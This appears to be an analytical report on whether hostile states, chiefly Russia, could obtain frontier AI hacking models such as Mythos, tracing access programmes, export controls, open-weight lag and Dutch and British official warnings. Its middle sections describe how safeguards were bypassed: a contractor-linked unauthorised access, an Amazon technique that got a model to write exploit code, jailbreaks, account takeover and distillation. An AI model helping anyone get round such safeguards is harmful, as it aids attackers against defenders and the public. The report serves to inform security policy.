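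Comparing a model with a person also leaves out the case that matters most for espionage, in which skilled people use the model. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, but it expected that a person steering them could improve the results. A hacking group with good staff could therefore gain from a model that was still worse than its best member.

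## Whether a hostile state could get Mythos or its equal

The experts in Politico's article worried about what malicious actors might do with Mythos once it was widely available. The link between the Dutch warning and Mythos therefore depends on whether Russian hackers can use it or a similar model. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. But a few outsiders were using it on the day it was announced, OpenAI had a model of similar strength within weeks, and the public got a version of Mythos Preview's successor, with added safeguards, two months after the announcement.

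### Who got in, and how long Europe waited

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and the partners Anthropic named were all American. Partners could simulate attacks on their own systems as part of their defensive work. Once the free credits ran out, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many provide power, water, health care or communications, or maintain software that others depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the new organisations.

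European authorities had seen very little of Mythos until then. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about the model in April, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not tested it. Only Britain had seen more, because AISI had already run its own tests.

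Banks also had to wait for Mythos. On 21 April, the day of the MIVD's report, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) quoted one source who expected access within days and another who thought it might take weeks. Twelve weeks later, Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, reported that only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the British operations of American lenders. The wait was partly because the US government opposed exporting the model widely, though the US Treasury secretary cleared three large Japanese banks to use it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI*.

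ENISA waited even longer for access. Anthropic made the offer after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides then had to agree on terms, and heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) confirmed only in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to the April model. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

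OpenAI partly made up for the EU's lack of access to Mythos by offering the EU its GPT-5.5 model in the spring. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* lists Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica among the European companies that already had GPT-5.5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had two newer OpenAI models by September.

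### The outsiders who got in on the first day

Late on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Politico's article had apparently gone online some hours earlier. Its experts described a danger that would begin with wide release, but unauthorized users already had access to the model.

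The group did not need to defeat the model's safeguards or break any encryption. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access. The group then guessed where to find Mythos on the contractor's systems, using information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

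The reporting did not tie the group to any government. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, describes a group on the chat service Discord known for seeking information about unreleased AI models. Its members reportedly used Mythos regularly, but the claim that they did not use it for hacking came from an anonymous source. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't establish everything it did with the model.

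The public found out because somebody talked to a reporter two weeks after the group got in, and Fortune wrote that the group still had access. The case matters for Russia because an intelligence service that found the same opening would have told nobody. There is no evidence that one found it, but the restriction was clearly weaker in its first two weeks than the April articles assumed.

### From a closed programme to a public model

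On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same new model but with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to everybody. When someone asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and pick out the risky requests. Anthropic set them to catch many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

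Until June, a hostile state had to gain access to a model that Anthropic kept restricted. After that, anyone with an account could use a model as capable as Mythos 5, and only the safeguards prevented them from using its hacking capabilities.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

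Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow finding that did not justify recalling a product. The company later tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

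The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

| Date (2026) | What changed | Who could use it |
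|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expanded | About 150 more, once they met the security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | Everyone (Fable 5); a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | US export-control order | Nobody, for either new model |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 partly restored | Approved US organisations |
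| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Everyone |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 added to Claude Security, a code-scanning product | Business customers, who see its findings but cannot write to the model |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 added to the Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 released | Everyone (Fable 5.2); vetted organisations and professionals (Mythos 5.2) |

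By the autumn, Mythos models were no longer uniquely dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The public gets Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says these block most hacking work. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

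### Getting in through an account

A hostile state could try to trick the safeguards of a public model, or it could try to get an account with fewer safeguards.

For the first, a hostile state would need a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so it relies on making jailbreaks hard to develop, watching for misuse and closing accounts. A state has more resources for developing a jailbreak than a criminal does, but a long espionage campaign gives the company many chances to notice.

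The second way has become somewhat easier to attempt, because many more people can now apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, all of which include recent Mythos models:

- The lowest is for defensive work. An individual with an ordinary paid subscription can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- The middle level allows people to develop exploits and test systems they have permission to attack. Only organisations can apply, with evidence of their security work, and each can have up to 75 users.
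- The highest is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government.

These checks should stop a casual impostor. An intelligence service is better at producing convincing identities, and it could take over the account of someone who has already passed the checks. Stolen passwords were among the main tools of the Russian group that Anthropic exposed in September. Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login, and from 15 December even participants at the lowest level must use one that resists phishing. It also stores most participants' conversations for a time to look for misuse.

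The evidence so far is mixed. In the only publicly known case of outsiders using Mythos, the Discord group got in through a contractor, which a better safeguard on the model would not have prevented. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos in the operations it described in September, though those operations predated the October expansion.

### Stealing the model itself

Anyone who stole Mythos's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, could run it on their own computers. Anthropic could not see the conversations, cut off access or update the safeguards. Stealing the weights would be the most valuable way for a state to get Mythos, and probably the hardest.

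Reports of the April incident describe people using the model where it was already running, not copying it. Anthropic's announcements about access between April and October mention no theft of the weights, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since a careful thief would leave few signs and a company might not publicise a loss.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, but nobody can withdraw it once it exists. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, because distillation requests are among those that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model, according to Axios.

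### Models from other companies

A hostile state that had no access to Mythos in the spring could have tried to misuse OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead. That model was nearly as strong and publicly available, though it had its own safeguards.

In June, Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The prediction about capability now looks cautious, at least for OpenAI, whose newest models had overtaken Mythos by December. Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits its most capable hacking model to trusted partners.

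These companies can all monitor their users and close accounts, and the US government can order them to cut off foreign users. None of these controls work once a company publishes its model for anyone to download.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a user can run one on a private computer with no account or monitoring, and can usually train away its refusals to help with attacks. Open-weight models are therefore the most likely source of a model equal to Mythos for a state that wants to work in secret. The LAMEHUG malware of 2025 already used an open-weight model.

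AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the best measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI gave both kinds of model the same hacking tasks, then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on individual tasks as the best closed models of February. In AISI's simulated networks, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. These results put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) had reported in June that an AISI official estimated the lag at 5 to 7 months.

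If that lag applied to Mythos, an open-weight model should have matched it between early August and early November 2026. With the older lag of up to 10 months, the date could be as late as February 2027. But AISI warned against this kind of projection. Its estimate measures how long open models took to catch up with closed models released by February, before Mythos and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Open models might need longer to match jumps that large.

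A second assessment in July suggests that they did. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights the company planned to publish at the end of that month. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to build a complete exploit for a flaw they had been told about, which was also the skill at which Mythos had most clearly beaten earlier models.

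By November the gap looked much smaller, at least on some tasks. The testing company Vals had models attack two kinds of simulated company network. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's restricted hacking model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

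Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an even more striking result from an Israeli security company called A Security. The company planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent in each run, more than any model from Google, OpenAI or xAI. The best of those found 86 per cent, a difference of about one flaw in 14. The models worked inside A Security's own system of four AI agents, which may have made up for some of their weaknesses. Planted flaws in web applications are also probably easier to find than the decades-old flaws in operating systems that made Mythos famous.

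Neither November test included Mythos, so they don't show whether an open model has caught up with it. As of December, open-weight models are probably still roughly 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on most hacking tasks, and perhaps further behind at writing difficult exploits. An open-weight model about as good as Mythos was in April at many of these tasks may well exist already, but one as good as Mythos was in November almost certainly does not, unless the lag has nearly vanished since the summer.

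For Russia, the April model is the more relevant standard. The fear in the news was about what hackers could do with that model, and some of the systems they would attack have improved more slowly than AI. An American export order also has no effect on a Chinese model already running on a Russian server.

### What Russian hackers are known to have used

CERT-UA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all described Russian hackers using AI, but none of their accounts establishes that a Russian state group used Mythos or a model of the same class. In the best-documented case, the group that Anthropic exposed in September used the company's less restricted models. In its brief for April, CERT-EU also summarised a Russian-linked operation that mapped the communications of France's nuclear forces, but did not mention an AI model in that summary.

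Anthropic's account stops in August, before cheap and capable open models appeared in November, so there may be use that nobody has seen. If a Russian group now runs one of those models, investigators would have to infer it from traces in a victim's network, but a well-written exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The defenders' head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Its case for doing so never depended on keeping the model's abilities from hostile states forever. Open-weight models, which come without lasting safeguards, were at least four months behind Mythos, and probably more.

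Defenders used the time to find flaws. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by June. The company said the new bottleneck was the human work of confirming each flaw, reporting it to the software's maker, writing a fix and getting users to install it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced part of Anthropic's response, $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

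The head start helped some organisations that never had access to Mythos. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a Dutch ministry or a British bank gets the fix too, so Europe's long wait was less damaging than some of the complaints suggested. But only the bank can search the software it wrote for itself, and for that it needed Mythos or something like it. GPT-5.5 was a reasonable substitute where OpenAI offered it.

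Attackers can also learn where a flaw was by comparing the versions of the program before and after the fix. An organisation that installs fixes within days benefits from the 10,000 discoveries with almost no downside, but one that takes two months could be worse off for a while, because many people can then exploit flaws that nobody knew about before.

How these effects balance out is unknown. Anthropic has published how many flaws its partners found, but its June and August announcements give no estimate of how many attacks this prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to make because it would require knowing which flaws an attacker would otherwise have found and used.

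## How officials later connected AI models with state hacking

The Dutch government itself connected the MIVD's report with Mythos on 29 June 2026, ten weeks after Politico's article. Members of parliament had asked the defence minister about hackers who use AI to speed up their attacks. The minister answered partly by referring them to earlier government answers about Mythos. No minister claimed in either set of answers that Russian hackers had the model.

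### Twelve questions about Mythos

The exchange about Mythos began separately from the MIVD's report. On 24 April, after NRC reported that unauthorised people might have got into the model, a member for the liberal party D66 and one for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA sent the government twelve questions. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) asked whether the uncontrolled spread of advanced models raises the risk of cyberattacks and automated fraud. They also asked what part such models play in the current threat, whether governments should use Mythos to find and close flaws in their own systems, and whether ministers knew enough about models being leaked or stolen. They didn't ask about Russia or any other state.

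The justice minister and the state secretary for the digital economy replied on 1 June in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (Van Weel and Aerts, 2026). They argued mainly that the risks do not come from one particular model. Freely available models were getting close to the abilities of the restricted ones, they said, and a model's abilities come largely from its "harness", the software that surrounds it and lets it carry out tasks.

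The first reason has held up well, judging by the results of DeepSeek's open models in November. The second is weaker. The ministers relied on the leaked source code of Claude Code, which can show how elaborate a harness is but not how much a better model would add to it. A harness alone is also unlikely to explain Mythos's huge lead over Opus 4.6 in the Firefox experiment.

The ministers said AI could help both attackers and defenders work faster and on a larger scale. Attackers can use it to search for vulnerabilities, develop code, personalise phishing messages and process large amounts of data, while defenders can use it to spot unusual network traffic, check systems automatically and respond to incidents. Their most specific worry was that AI could greatly shorten the time between discovering a flaw and first using it in an attack. The experts in Politico's article had a similar fear,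 but the ministers applied it to a broad trend that included Mythos, and they named no state or hacking group.

In one of their questions, the two members assumed that Anthropic would soon release Mythos to the general public. The ministers did not point out that Anthropic had no plan to do so. The members had named the wrong model, but eight days after the ministers replied, Anthropic released Fable 5, which was roughly the kind of model they had expected.

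### Why ministers did not want to rely on Mythos

The cabinet urged restraint in letting government bodies use Mythos, or any other model from a supplier outside Europe, to look for flaws. Citing independent research they did not name, Van Weel and Aerts said access to the most advanced models is often unnecessary for this work. They also argued that such access would make the Netherlands more dependent on companies that set the terms, and that the government could safely arrange AI searches for flaws if it did not tie them to one supplier.

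The argument about necessity has some merit. A ministry that wants to repair its own software mostly needs to find flaws, and cheaper models were already good at that. If it has enough people to check the reports, it doesn't need Mythos's skill at writing exploits. Other European authorities weighed this differently, and ENISA eventually accepted Anthropic's offer of access.

Events soon supported the ministers' argument about dependence, which included a warning that a supplier can restrict access to a model. Eleven days after that warning, the American export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Two D66 members asked about the shutdown on 17 June. The state secretary (whose name is spelled Aerts in the June letter) answered on 31 August, also on behalf of the foreign minister, in Aerdts (2026), *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van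 Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*.

In the June letter, the ministers avoided several of the questions. They confirmed that they knew of the NRC report but did not comment on the break-in. When asked whether they had enough insight into leaked and stolen models, they described what the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose, without answering yes or no. They thought it was too early for stricter transparency rules because the Act's obligations for general-purpose models had applied only since August 2025.

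Britain could test Mythos in April because it had AISI. The reply shows that the Dutch government was still studying whether to set up an independent institute based on the British example, and expected the study to run until September. Until it has one, Dutch ministers mostly have to rely on others' tests to judge a model like Mythos.

### The defence minister's answers in June

On 19 June, the parliamentary defence committee sent the minister its questions about the MIVD's annual report, and it received the answers ten days later. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains both. Members of the Christian Democratic party CDA wrote there that they had read that "actors" use AI to automate their cyberattacks, making them faster and more advanced.

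This claim differs somewhat from what the MIVD wrote in April. The MIVD's sentence was about Russian actors, qualified AI's role three times, and did not describe the attacks as more advanced. The version the minister had to respond to did not mention Russia and left out the qualifications. The CDA members may have combined the sentence with another document, since they were also discussing the MIVD's plan for 2026.

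The members asked how the MIVD would protect itself against such attacks, and what the growing threat meant for economic security, essential services and citizens' trust in the government. The minister began by repeating, almost word for word, the passage about attackers and defenders from the answers of 1 June. The minister then referred the members to the same answers for the effects on society and the economy.

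The referral only partly helped them. The answers about Mythos cover dependence on foreign suppliers, which is a matter of economic security, and the laws that protect personal data and government networks. They don't address citizens' trust in the government.

The cross-reference shows that the government treated the MIVD's remark and Mythos as parts of one subject, much as Politico had done, but it is poor evidence of anything more. Ministries often reuse approved text to save work and avoid contradicting each other, and the reused passage came from two ministers' answers to questions about a different event. It gave the members no new information about Russian hackers.

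### Three ways to defend against AI

The minister was more specific about what the defence ministry itself was doing, and listed three measures:

- It works on its own cybersecurity, following its existing cyber strategy.
- It is building the ability to hinder its opponents' AI, which the minister called "counter-AI", partly with outside research partners.
- It gathers intelligence on the AI abilities of states with offensive cyber programmes, so that it can take the right countermeasures in time.

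Cybersecurity helps no matter which model an attacker uses, and it is the only one of the three measures that other organisations can copy. The minister considered counter-AI necessary but did not explain what it would involve. The third measure is the most relevant to the question the April articles raised, because it is how the Dutch services might find out if a Russian group obtained Mythos or an equally good model. Parliament would probably hear of such a finding only in confidence.

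D66 members asked about the MIVD's own use of AI. The service uses it to recognise patterns, sort and translate material, process documents and search large amounts of data. The minister stressed that AI never replaces human judgement at the service, and acknowledged that models become outdated and staff need constant training.

Nobody on the committee asked which Russian groups used AI or how the MIVD knew. The minister's other answers suggest that such questions would have gone unanswered. When members of the right-wing party PVV asked about the assumptions behind the MIVD's estimate of how soon Russia could fight NATO, the minister replied that discussing the underlying sources would harm national security. The minister also refused to say how many officials had fallen victim to the Signal and WhatsApp campaign, though the members learned that it was still going on.

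### The joint statement of September

On 24 September the MIVD signed a broader warning with the AIVD, the counterterrorism coordinator NCTV, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the police, the Public Prosecution Service and CIO Rijk, the central government's IT office. The three-page statement is mainly an appeal to the heads of companies and public bodies.

According to NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, the seven bodies expect AI to increase the number, scale and complexity of cyberattacks. AI also lets more kinds of people carry out attacks, and it finds and exploits vulnerabilities ever faster. Attacks can become more advanced and stay hidden for longer. *Siber tehditler boyut değiştiriyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, adds that the signatories mentioned easier malware development, more convincing phishing and large-scale disinformation tailored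 to individuals.

The signatories wrote that attackers don't need the most advanced models, because existing, easily accessible ones are enough. They did not name any models. Nieuws.nl's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor gemak cyberaanvallen met AI*, a report from the news agency ANP, mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but these are ANP's own examples of widely available models. Neither the NCSC's summary nor these two reports mention Russia or any other state.

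In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had also warned that AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. But they pointed to the most advanced models, which they thought could exceed the industry's expectations, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*.

The two positions are compatible. The Dutch statement is true of many attacks. The Russian group that Anthropic exposed the same month, for example, had done a great deal of damage with ordinary versions of Claude. But attackers can still benefit significantly from the best models, because against a well-protected network a better model can succeed where a weaker one fails, as happened in AISI's Zero Energy test.

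The public material contains little evidence for the September claims. The NCSC's summary has no figures and no example of an attack that used AI. It describes long outages and the theft of names, addresses and citizen service numbers as results of poor defences, and does not attribute them to AI. Marc Kuipers, who heads the NCTV, said the signatories did not want to wait for large-scale consequences before warning people. This is a sensible reason to warn early, and it implies that Kuipers thought the worst effects were still to come.

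### What the seven bodies asked of executives

The signatories asked executives to get the basics of security in order, consider whether their security was still good enough, and take signals about AI seriously. They gave the most detail on the basics, telling organisations to install updates promptly, monitor their systems closely, expose fewer of them to attack and replace those that no longer receive security updates. Cumhuriyet reports that the signatories called it indefensible if an attack succeeds because an organisation installed an update late or not at all.

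Installing updates promptly can't stop an attack through a zero-day. The statement's advice that organisations should assume an attacker can get in and prepare accordingly is more useful against such attacks. For instance, a hospital that keeps its patient records separate from its office computers limits the damage however an attacker gets in.

The seven bodies considered the most important step to be more about leadership and awareness than technology. They also asked organisations to invest in changing behaviour and to report incidents to the police, as Nieuws.nl notes. All this was arguably good advice before anyone used AI for hacking. The signatories would probably agree, since they wrote that AI magnifies long-standing weaknesses.

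The Dutch cybersecurity act, which had come into force on 15 August, made some of this mandatory for many organisations. Organisations that the act classes as essential or important must assess any specific warning they receive about a vulnerability or threat, decide whether to change their defences, and record the outcome. They don't have to follow every warning, but the defence minister told parliament in June that supervisors could demand information, give binding instructions and impose fines.

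### April and September compared

The MIVD signed both texts, five months apart, but their wording differs on almost every point relevant to the April news stories.

| | The MIVD's three sentences, April | The seven bodies, September |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Russian actors | Malicious actors in general |
| What AI contributes to | A high pace | More attacks, which are also larger and more complex |
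| AI's share | One means of partial automation, itself only one reason for the pace | Not specified |
| Forecast | None | Attacks will increase |
| Models | None mentioned | Accessible models are enough; none named |

Both texts describe automation. The Dutch press release, which Blik op Nieuws' *AI versnelt en vergroot de dreiging* reproduces, states that attackers use AI mainly (*vooral*) to automate their techniques, speed them up or make them more efficient. "Mainly" refers to the purpose for which attackers use AI, not to how much of their work it does, so that share, which the MIVD had not specified in April, was still unspecified in September.

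The bigger change is that the September signatories focused on AI itself, whereas the MIVD in April had described Russian hackers and mentioned AI as one of their tools. The signatories also mentioned AI's ability to search for vulnerabilities, which had made people worry about Mythos. The MIVD had not mentioned this ability in its sentences on Russia. But the signatories linked it to AI in general and said that ordinary models were already enough for attacks.

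The change doesn't prove that the MIVD had learned something new. The annual report describes what the service observed, state by state, while the statement was meant to persuade executives, who need the same protection against a Russian spy as against a criminal. The police and prosecutors, who mostly deal with criminals, also signed the statement. ANP opened its report by saying that "criminals" use AI in this way, although the signatories had used a word that covers all malicious actors. New evidence may well have played a part too, but the signatories did not publish any.

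### The NCTV's report in November

Dutch officials came closest to connecting AI with state hacking again in November, when the NCTV published its annual cybersecurity assessment. Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* reports that hackers had long used AI to prepare attacks, by choosing targets or writing phishing messages, and that the NCTV now saw it being used in the attacks themselves. Hackers use AI to write and refine malware, and some malware contacts an AI model during an attack to get instructions or have its code rewritten. The LAMEHUG malware of 2025 worked similarly.

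The November assessment lists dozens of cases from around the world since August 2025, whereas the September statement lists none. They include a data theft at the telecom company Odido and Russia's hacking of cameras along military routes. The NCTV noticed that criminals and countries were increasingly using AI, and it named Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries with offensive cyber programmes.

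In ANP's account, the NCTV made a general observation about countries and named Russia as one with such a programme, but did not say that AI had helped the Russians hack the cameras. This observation supports the concern about states and AI more strongly than anything in the September statement, but the MIVD's April sentence remained the more direct claim about Russia.

Reporters asked Justice Minister Van Weel whether anyone could still be safe now that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to exploit. He thought so, because AI also helps defenders find them. The NCTV wrote that defenders may eventually have to use AI if attacks keep getting faster.

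### The head of MI6 on AI and Russia

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave a speech at a conference in Doha. Much of it was about AI, but she also discussed Russia. According to bdnews24.com's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), Metreweli warned that AI might make it easier to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons and to attack critical infrastructure. She also said it could cause widespread and complex cyber disruption, but did not blame this danger on Russia in particular.

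Metreweli said that Moscow was stepping up sabotage, assassination attempts, espionage and cyberattacks across Europe because it was frustrated by its lack of progress in Ukraine, and she did not cite AI as a cause of this escalation.

She joined the two subjects in one sentence, about influence on public opinion. She expected more "cognitive warfare" because Russia was greatly increasing its budget for misinformation and because "AI scales personalised manipulation". She gave these as separate causes, but most listeners would understand that Russia uses AI for this purpose, and they would probably be right. The sentence did not concern hacking. Similarly, a year before its April report, the MIVD had linked Russia's use of AI to influence operations but not yet to hacking.

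Press reports both strengthened and weakened this link. Flash.gr's *Η επικεφαλής της MI6 προειδοποιεί για ένα ζοφερό 2027*, a Greek report that draws on the BBC, presents Metreweli as saying outright that Russia uses AI to expand its disinformation. Nieuws.nl's Dutch report, *MI6 waarschuwt voor AI en Russische operaties in Europa* (2026), quotes the part about Russia's budget but omits the part about AI, so its two warnings appear unconnected.

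Metreweli also proposed different remedies from those of the Dutch. She wanted developers to let others test their models before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and she wanted Western countries and China to agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting. These measures target the companies and governments that control the strongest models. They would do little against a Russian group that already runs an openly available model. The Dutch advice on updates and preparation is better suited to that kind of attacker.
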